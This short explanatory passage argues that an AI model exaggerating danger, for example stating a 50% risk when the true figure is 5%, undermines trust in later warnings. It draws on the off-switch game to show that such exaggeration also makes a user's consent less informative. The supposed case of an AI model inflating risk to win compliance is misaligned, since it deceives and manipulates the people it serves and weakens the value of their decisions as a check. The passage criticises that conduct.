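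The assistant also shouldn't exaggerate the danger, even to get someone to accept good advice. Suppose the true risk of serious harm is 5%, and the assistant says it is 50%. More people may comply, but of every 100 who refuse, about 95 will come to no serious harm. They will then have good reason to discount the next warning, even if the risk really is 50%.

Exaggeration also makes the user's answer less informative. In the off-switch game, waiting for the person's decision is valuable because their choice shows whether the action is good for them. If a patient agrees to surgery after hearing a false figure, the assistant learns only what the patient would choose if the figure were true.
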